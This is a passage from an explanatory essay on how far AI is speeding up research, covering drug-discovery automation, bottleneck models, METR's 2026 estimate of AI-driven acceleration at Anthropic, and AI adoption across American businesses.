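Gross roughly estimated that if corn counties had adopted tractors as readily as wheat counties did, about 32% of Midwestern farms would have had one in 1930, instead of 26%. Most farms still wouldn't have had one, because even farmers whose land suited the early tractors were taking many years to buy them. Inventing a version of AI that suits every user would likewise remove only the first delay, the wait for a suitable product. AI research would also have to shorten the second, the time people take to adopt a product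 that already suits them. It could do that by making AI much cheaper and easier to use, as tractor makers gradually did with their machines.

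## What happened when parts of research were automated in the past?

In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett argue that automating significant parts of research has not made science dramatically faster. Software libraries (collections of ready-made code) have replaced much of the programming researchers used to do, language models help write the rest, and laboratories have bought many kinds of labour-saving equipment. Erdil and Barnett call the benefits "rather marginal" and infer that research tasks depend heavily on one another, so speeding up a few achieves little.

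They give no measurements to support this. Drug discovery is a good test because companies automated part of it on a very large scale and we can count the new drugs that followed.

### Machines that test compounds

The search for a drug often starts with a compound that acts on a protein involved in a disease. Laboratory staff used to weigh and dilute each candidate by hand, at a pace of about 20,000 compounds a year according to *High-throughput screening of nanoparticles in drug delivery*. High-throughput screening replaced most of this manual work with machines that test compounds in plastic plates, each with 96 tiny wells.

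Pfizer began testing its synthetic compounds with high-throughput screening in 1986, at 800 a week, and reached 7,200 a week by 1989, according to *Origin and evolution of high throughput screening* (2007). By 1992, screening supplied the starting compounds for about 40% of its discovery projects. *Team building and leadership in the successful implementation of automation* (Hook, 1996) described similar progress at Bristol-Myers Squibb and its competitors. Testing 150,000 compounds, which had once taken two years, now took months, and one company reported a method that could handle more than 30,000 samples a day.

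New methods also increased the number of compounds one chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800 times during the 1980s and 1990s. *Abstracts of papers presented at the ISLAR*, from a 1996 conference on laboratory automation, notes that the slow step in drug discovery had historically been making compounds, but was now testing them. Screening machines sped up the testing, and Hook expected the companies that made the best use of them to enjoy "overflowing drug pipelines into the next century".

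### Fewer new drugs for the money

The number of new drugs approved in the United States stayed at about 20 to 30 a year even as parts of drug research were automated, while the cost of each one grew. In 2012, Jack Scannell and three colleagues showed that the number approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling roughly a hundredfold by 2010. They called this "Eroom's law", which is "Moore's law" with "Moore" spelled backwards. Moore's law is the rule of thumb for the rapid improvement of computer chips.

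Screening may still have helped. Productivity had been falling for more than 30 years before Pfizer's machines started work, and it might have fallen faster without them. Of 58 drugs approved between 1991 and 2008 whose starting compound is known, 19 came from high-throughput screening. *Impact of high-throughput screening in biomedical research* (2011) calls it a myth that screening helped to cause the decline.

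But automated screening was clearly not enough to reverse the decline in drugs produced per dollar. Suppose testing compounds had made up a tenth of the cost of a new drug. If machines had made the testing free, each dollar would have produced 11% more drugs, and a decline at the average pace would have cancelled that gain in less than a year and a half.

In a later essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell blames much of the decline on the success of earlier drugs. When a patent expires, the drug typically becomes about 90% cheaper and works as well as before. Generic drugs now fill more than 90% of American prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. A new drug has to be better than these generics, so companies have moved to diseases that researchers have repeatedly failed to treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's. Companies also gave up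 some productive methods for good reasons. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors quickly learned what worked by trying drugs on patients in ways that would horrify people today.

Scannell thinks the main limit now is the quality of the tests. Before trying a compound on people, researchers try it on a model of the disease, such as cells in a dish or a sick mouse. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, measured a model's quality by the correlation between its results and those in patients. In their simulations, a change of 0.1 in that correlation could outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of compounds tested.

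A simplified version shows why. Suppose a company tests many compounds and develops the one with the best score. If the scores and the real effects both follow a bell curve, the winner will on average be better than a typical compound by this many standard deviations:

| Correlation with results in patients | 1,000 compounds tested | 10,000 tested | 100,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
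| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as testing ten times as many compounds. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 helps more than testing a hundred times as many.

Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average quality of the models has fallen. Good models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure led to good drugs, which left little reason to keep using the models. Researchers still use the poor models because the diseases they represent remain uncured. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials based on models that, Scannell says, nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. Companies also have little reason to pay for better models, because once a trial proves that a new approach works, competitors can copy it without paying for the model. The idea that model quality has fallen is still a hypothesis, since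 nobody can directly measure the quality of most models.

The downward trend stopped around 2010, and approvals per year have roughly doubled since. This recovery is modest compared with the hundredfold fall before it, and each new drug now suits fewer patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases.

### DNA sequencing and AlphaFold

Scannell credits the recovery partly to genetics, where automation has been much more successful. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster between the 1970s and 2012. The first human genome took an international project more than a decade, while a laboratory can now sequence one in days. Geneticists can therefore find patients whose rare disease comes from the same faulty gene, and researchers can build a model of the disease that predicts fairly well which treatments will help those patients.

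Sequencing has done much less for common diseases, in which a single faulty gene usually matters less. The slow step in genetics used to be reading DNA, but now it is working out how an illness results from many genes combined with everything else in a patient's life.

Biologists used to determine a protein's shape by experiment, which could take months or years. AlphaFold, an AI system that DeepMind described in 2021, predicts the shape from the protein's sequence of amino acids, often accurately enough to replace the experiment. It transformed structural biology, and its creators won a Nobel Prize for it.

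But a chemist can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking the protein will help a patient. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) lists some of the work that remains in designing a cancer drug. Researchers have to learn how chemical changes to the protein affect what it does, find a compound that is potent enough and has few side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. Jones (not the Charles Jones whose growth models were discussed earlier) concludes that AlphaFold by itself does little to speed up drug design as a whole.

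Whether automation transforms research depends on how broadly we define the goal. AlphaFold automates most of the process of finding a protein's shape, but only a small part of the process of finding a drug. Erdil and Barnett's claim is therefore right about drug discovery, but not about the narrower goal of finding a protein's shape.

### From human computers to software libraries

Observatories and armies once employed people called "computers" to do long calculations by hand, until electronic machines took over nearly all of this work. Jones estimates that it would take him a lifetime to invert by hand one of the large tables of numbers used in modern statistics. His computer does it in about a minute, but economics has not sped up by anything like that factor.

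This is because faster arithmetic doesn't help with the rest of an economist's project. Someone who wants to use confidential American government data, for example, has to think of a question and a way to answer it, get approval from the Census Bureau, travel to a secure data centre, learn how the databases work, and get clearance to publish the results.

Automation also created new work for people. Several women who had calculated artillery tables by hand became the first programmers of the army's ENIAC computer. Software libraries later automated much of the programming too, and a researcher can now run a complicated statistical test with one line of code. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who observed that computers enormously improved some essential tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important work.

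In some fields, automating part of the research had more than a marginal effect. Forecasting the weather by solving equations was impractical before electronic computers, because people couldn't finish the calculations before the weather arrived. Calculation was the slowest step, and automating it made these forecasts practical.

### How the slowest task limits the rest

Jones's model explains these differences with three quantities: the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive the machines are at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the whole. He combines the output *r* of each task like this:

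rate of progress is proportional to [average of *r*^θ]^(1/θ)

This is the same kind of formula as the earlier one for compute and researchers, with θ in place of ρ. At θ = −1 (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), the slow tasks largely determine the result.

The same rule applies to time. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI does eight weeks of the work instantly but doesn't speed up the other two. The project now takes two weeks, so research goes five times as fast, however good the AI is at those eight weeks of work. If AI instead did that work ten times as fast, the project would take 2.8 weeks, and research would go about 3.6 times as fast.

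The fivefold limit on the speedup holds only if the remaining work gets no extra help. If the laboratory moved all its staff to that work, and five times as many people could do it in a fifth of the time, research would go 25 times as fast. Extra staff might speed up data collection in this way, but they can't make a patient respond to a drug any sooner.

A 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones provides evidence for strong bottlenecks. They found that θ was below zero in all of the hundreds of scientific and technical fields they examined, and typically about −1. But they compared teams of people with different abilities, so the result may not carry over exactly to machines.

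With θ at −1, and machines receiving a third of research spending at the start, Jones's formula gives these upper limits:

| Share of researchers' current tasks that machines take over | Maximum increase in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| 99% | 22,500 times |

These figures assume that every machine, including microscopes and particle accelerators, becomes infinitely productive, and that laboratories spend the savings on the remaining human tasks. They also describe only the initial increase, before further discoveries become harder to make. Even so, the first row helps explain why past improvements in instruments and computers did so little, since making a machine vastly better at a task it already does doesn't help with the other tasks.

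### Does partial automation tell us anything about full automation?

People who expect a sudden acceleration can reply that nobody has ever automated all of research, so past automation is weak evidence of what would happen if AI did. Jones's table supports them, since automating 99% of tasks instead of 90% raises the limit a hundredfold, and neither screening machines nor software libraries came close to 90%. If bottlenecks are strong, progress should stay modest until AI automates the last human tasks and then speed up sharply, as growth does in Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario. The slow progress Erdil and Barnett point to is therefore compatible with a sudden acceleration later, or with none.

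Earlier machines also mostly increased the quantity of work, by testing more compounds or doing more sums, while people decided what was worth testing. An AI system that could predict more accurately than tests in mice which drugs will help patients would improve those decisions, and Scannell and Bosley's results suggest that this could help more than another hundredfold increase in screening. Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect on drug development in the near term, because the biological data were too poor to train it well. He wrote before today's AI agents existed, but better agents would still need better data, which is slow and expensive to collect.

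Full automation wouldn't guarantee a large acceleration either. In one of Jones's examples, machines that already do half of all research tasks take over the other half, but have no greater advantage over people in the new tasks than in the old ones. Progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. For a much larger speedup, the machines also have to be much better or cheaper than the researchers they replace.

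"Full" automation also has to cover more than the researchers' work. Jones expects very capable AI to speed up mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all of that work is thinking. Drug development and particle physics would speed up much less, because they require so much experiment. AI research is closer to software design, although a shortage of compute for experiments could hold it back.

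## How far has AI taken over research so far?

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, the organisation that measures AI systems' time horizons, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. The finding applies to well-specified tasks, such as coding problems with a right answer. People still ran the research, so AI was mostly assisting them rather than automating their work in the strict sense.

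### What METR measured

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. It interviewed about 15 staff and saw test scores for unreleased models, the compute used in training, staff numbers, internal surveys and records of code changes. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

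The main published evidence is a series of benchmark scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared Anthropic's models from before and after October 2025 and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

When METR tried other reasonable methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, though most were close to 2. Its overall judgement also draws on evidence that it couldn't publish. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, and its staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

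Three unreleased models also affect the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that they finished training between July and October. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can't test those models, so they can't verify the difference.

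### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's compute use was growing no faster than before. METR's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then be multiplying the company's speed by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2), not doubling it.

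Little of the reasoning behind the 80% is public. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez points out that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours by itself. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues had found promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

In informal Slack polls, the company's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

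Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but they typically thought it made them three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

### Why researchers might be ten times as fast

Doubling overall progress would require much more than doubling researchers' speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

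Cotra's calculation divides the progress of AI models between more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

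Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 1, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises her estimate to about ten times as much labour. She describes this as every researcher doing ten days of work in one day, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers.

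This is close to the staff's estimate of 12 times, but the match depends on the elasticity. With equal weights and the elasticity of 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett prefer, doubling research input would take about five times as much labour, and tripling it about 26 times as much. Because the elasticity is so uncertain, the match does little to confirm either figure.

Other estimates of the help researchers get are lower, though they are older and measure narrower things. In spring 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, but acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had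 still made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree with this calculation, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress reaches three times its old pace in January 2027. If Anthropic's algorithms were already improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before in October 2026, the company was a few months ahead of the scenario. But not all of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI, and this comparison doesn't show whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

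### Could something else explain the scores?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the published scores are compatible with a much smaller acceleration. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run than their predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. According to Rodriguez, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for that jump.

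METR's trend since October 2025 is about 29 points a year, up from about 15 before. If the larger training run accounted for seven or eight of those 29 points, about 21 would remain, which is 1.4 times the earlier pace. This is consistent with METR's finding about compute, because a company's supply of compute can grow steadily while it trains a much larger model only occasionally.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and reached a similar conclusion. A jump alone doesn't fit the scores, but a jump followed by progress at about 1.6 times the earlier pace fits them quite well. On either reading, Anthropic has sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure.

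Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. That is a reason to give the estimate more weight than the graph alone would justify, but only to the extent that we trust METR's judgement.

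In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger offers an explanation for the speedup in Anthropic's scores that doesn't involve AI doing research. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it had trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Anthropic may simply have started to benefit from the same method a year later.

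METR partly agrees. It thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, but that such causes can't explain why the faster pace has lasted. However, OpenAI's faster pace lasted too, and AI agents weren't good enough in 2024 to have caused it. The fact that Anthropic's faster pace has lasted is therefore weak evidence that AI caused it, unless the redacted data rule out a change of training method.

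Comparisons with other companies are also ambiguous. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, whose estimates of the return to research appeared earlier, expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it after checking it against public data.

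### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details about the causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the most important claim, which is how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

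McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI can't yet, without human help, make the most important contributions to training a model. But METR saw early signs that AI would soon do more research on its own. It found no shortage of compute, data or ideas that seemed likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, although its view of these limits changed several times during the study.

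The index could overstate or understate progress. It measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much better the models have become at messier work. But METR also notes that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### Anthropic's changing account

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for acceleration caused by AI. Cotra explains that Anthropic reaches it when the company sees or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and when the increase is plausibly due to AI and not to compute or other inputs. The company's public statements moved towards that threshold during 2026:

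| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| September | R&D Automation Index | Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D in August |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | Progress is at least 1.5 times as fast |
| 2 November | First amendment to its share filing | It may reach the threshold imminently |
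| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has probably not reached the threshold |
| 10 November | Second amendment to its share filing | The company has reached the threshold |

Anthropic's measurements had drawn criticism before August. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that its staff survey was too small and crude to show much about the risk from automated research. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

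By August, the tests were also becoming too easy to measure further improvement. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lost some confidence in its assessment because models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests.

The private version of the August report was also less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold.

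Describing a figure of 1.97 as "less than two" was accurate but misleading, because the estimate was much too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The R&D Automation Index instead measures who does the work. It counts work as led by Claude if Claude did most of it while people supervised. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February and 26% in August. That is closer to automation than most of the help METR described, but the figure comes from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate the work.

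That share is also hard to convert into a speed-up. If Claude led a quarter of the work and that work took no human time, the staff would finish the whole job in three quarters of the time, making them a third faster. The gain would be smaller if supervision took a lot of time, and larger if Claude also helped with the rest, as it evidently does.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, which projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and possibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of tasks. Companies usually automate the easier tasks first, so the last ones may take much longer.

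Anthropic's 9 November system card is about one model, while its second share filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), is about the company's direction, which is why its November statements seem to conflict. Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and said it had not based this on what it had observed from current models. The threshold allows for this because it covers expected as well as observed progress.

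The filing is a forecast by people who know the unreleased models and the research plans. It doesn't show that any existing Claude model doubles the pace of research. The forecast also has consequences for Anthropic, which had promised to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely by the time it reached the threshold. According to Rodriguez, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications.

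UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic admitted in the first amendment that it didn't always notice a large acceleration immediately. Anthropic also said it didn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses this term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

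AI agents need a lot of supervision. People had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Delegating an eight-hour task still saves most of a day if a person spends only five minutes correcting the agent, but that person has to be available and notice the mistake.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such records of real work are a better guide than benchmarks. He finds that the length of research tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's time horizons would predict. He finds that data from Google also contradict those forecasts.

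Naam's criticism of the benchmarks is convincing, because a task that software can score automatically has to be tidier than most research. His comparison over time is less reliable, because researchers give agents harder and vaguer tasks as the agents improve, which can hold down the success rate. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to give old and new agents the same sample of real tasks.

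Research can also speed up even if the length of tasks that agents can complete grows slowly. A researcher can have ten agents each spend an hour on a different idea, then follow up the best result. None of the agents has to do a long project, but the researcher still learns more in a day. This may be why METR could find a large acceleration at Anthropic while Naam found that agents struggle with long pieces of research. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't published comparable records.

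### Mathematics and the laboratory

Mathematics is the field outside AI where AI's own contribution is clearest. Rodriguez mentions that AI helped settle a problem that had gone unsolved for 87 years. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had already claimed that the same model produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

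Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even a correct proof may be of little interest, and mathematicians still have to decide which results matter. The importance of the problems solved is therefore a better measure of progress than the number of manuscripts.

In mathematics, AI can now produce the finished result, whereas at Anthropic it mostly helps people with parts of a larger project. Mathematicians don't need an experiment to know that a checked proof is correct, but AI researchers still have to test a promising training method on a large model.

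METR notes that progress on mathematics tests hasn't sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve famous problems. A test of exercises with known answers may not measure the ability to find a new proof. In other fields, a system may instead score well on tidy exercises but be unable to carry out a study.

Biology has more of this second problem. AI scores well on computational tasks in drug discovery, but the index METR used at Anthropic doesn't measure laboratory work. A biology laboratory could try ten of Claude's ideas at once, as Anthropic's researchers do, but it would need staff, equipment and materials for ten experiments.

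## How far has AI spread through the rest of the economy?

By November 2026, a quarter of American businesses with employees were using AI, but few companies had seen much effect on their profits or their payroll. A company can use AI in one small part of its business for years before it produces more or needs fewer people. So the number of firms using AI is a poor guide to how much work AI does, how much output it adds or how many jobs it replaces.

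### Firms that use AI

The most representative American figures come from the Census Bureau, which sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks in "producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to "any of its business functions", so a bakery that uses a chatbot only to write job advertisements now counts as using AI.

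Willison (2026) points out in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that broadening the question made a large difference. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes to the narrower question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the broader one by February 2026. Some of the increase may be real, but we can't compare answers from before and after the change.

Under the broader wording, use has grown fairly steadily. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census figures, gives 17.3% of businesses in mid-November 2025, about 22% in late July 2026 and 24.6% at the start of October. A presidential order then required the bureau to change the question again, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new name has made little difference so far: 24.2%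 of businesses said yes in the first survey that used it and 25.0% in the second.

Large firms are well ahead of smaller ones in using AI. The table gives averages over six surveys up to 4 October 2026. Willison had an AI model calculate these averages from the bureau's spreadsheet.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
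| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |

The share of firms that use AI understates the share of people whose employer uses it, because most firms are small but large firms employ a lot of people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, and that these firms had 32% of employees.

AI use also varies by industry. In spring 2026, it was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes publishing and software, and 33.9% in finance and insurance (Your AI Reference, 2026). In October, it was 27.6% in health care and social assistance, a little above the national average. But nursing and residential care homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and similar clinics, which suggests that AI has spread less where more of the work is physical.

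Other surveys give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that nearly nine in ten respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey worked for an organisation that regularly used AI. The bank Goldman Sachs found 86% adoption among small businesses that had taken part in its training programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

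Much of the difference comes from who was surveyed. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in yearly revenue, and owners who sign up for a business course may be unusually keen on new tools. The Census survey also covers ordinary small firms, but it may miss some use. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) estimates that 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, up from 33% in August 2024. At about the same time, 32% worked for firms that reported using AI, possibly because some employees use chatbots without the knowledge of whoever fills in the Census form.

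Few of these firms rely heavily on AI. Only 18% of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated it into their main operations, and the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said their employer was expanding its use of AI agents beyond trials in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

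### Software work in every industry

The tasks people give to AI are much less evenly spread than the firms that use it. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that computing and mathematical occupations accounted for roughly 30% of use but only 4% of American jobs. Office and professional work made up much of the rest, while transport, cooking and construction were rare.

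The share of computing tasks seems to be falling in Claude's chat product, partly because programmers have moved to other tools. Computing tasks still made up 35% of chat conversations in February, according to an earlier report by Anthropic (2026). Between November and February, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations, as more people asked about sport, products and home repairs. Over a slightly longer period, computing's share rose in the API, which lets other software use Claude directly. People are less likely to supervise each step in the API, so a move there from chat may indicate a move from assistance to automation.

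AI use is also growing in some other kinds of work. The share of the API's traffic that came from automated trading and from sales work, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, at least doubled between November and February. In the Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses, the share of AI users who used it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, while the share who used it to write marketing material fell from 74% to 65%.

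Anthropic describes its early customers as highly technical, so the 30% figure for Claude may be too high for AI in general. On the other hand, counting conversations gives a request for a recipe the same weight as an afternoon of programming. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

McKinsey's respondents, who work in many industries and use many companies' models, also report a lot of software work. About a fifth said their organisation was expanding its use of coding agents beyond trials. Agents in general were most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. But retailers used them most in marketing and sales, while makers of cars, aircraft and computer chips used them in supply chains and production.

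These figures suggest a third pattern, in which AI automates software work first, both inside and outside research. AI research would then be automated early because so much of it is programming, and a programmer at an insurance company would feel the effects at about the same time as one at Anthropic. A biologist at a laboratory bench and a nurse would both feel them later. This fits the test results described earlier, in which AI did better at coding and computational science than at most other computer work.

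AI companies sell powerful coding agents to anyone who will pay, and outside programmers have adopted them quickly. Anthropic reports that the share of projects showing signs of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. AI research could still get ahead of other programming if AI companies kept their best models for themselves.

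Automating software development can also lead companies to automate other work. Suppose a clerk spends 100 hours a year copying figures from one system to another, which costs the company $3,000. A $12,000 program to do this would take four years to pay for itself, so the company may not bother. If a coding agent cuts the price to $1,000, the program pays for itself in four months. An ordinary program then does the copying, and AI is needed only to help write it.

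Companies are already using AI to build their own software. Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that interviewees described 100 internal tools they had built with AI, of which 80 automated tasks people used to do by hand and 20 replaced software the companies had bought. Cheap programming could therefore spread automation through offices fairly quickly, even if AI agents remained poor at using a screen, but it would do much less for work that involves lifting, cooking or caring for people.

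### Whether revenue shows broad use

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026, it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose. Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

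Todd likes revenue as a measure because it is harder to game than a benchmark, and companies probably wouldn't pay this much for something useless. But revenue doesn't show how many people use AI or what they use it for. The median researcher at OpenAI uses more than $150,000 worth of AI a year at the prices outside customers pay. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. Fewer than half a million people using that much AI could account for all of this revenue, and the world has many more programmers than that. Most customers spend far less, so the number of users must be much larger, but the revenue could still come mostly from programmers.

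Programming's share of revenue is probably larger than its share of conversations, because programming can use many more tokens than other tasks. Among work conversations in Claude's chat and office products, those that build an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. API customers pay by the token, though many other customers pay a fixed subscription. If programming made up 30% of sessions, and we assume each used five times as many tokens as other sessions, it would account for 68% of the tokens.

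The growth in revenue is good evidence that AI has spread across industries but weak evidence that it has spread across tasks, because customers outside the AI industry, such as banks, add to revenue even if they pay only for programming agents. Revenue growth might also slow before AI reaches many other tasks, since about 20% of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had already limited their use of AI.

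### More activity than output

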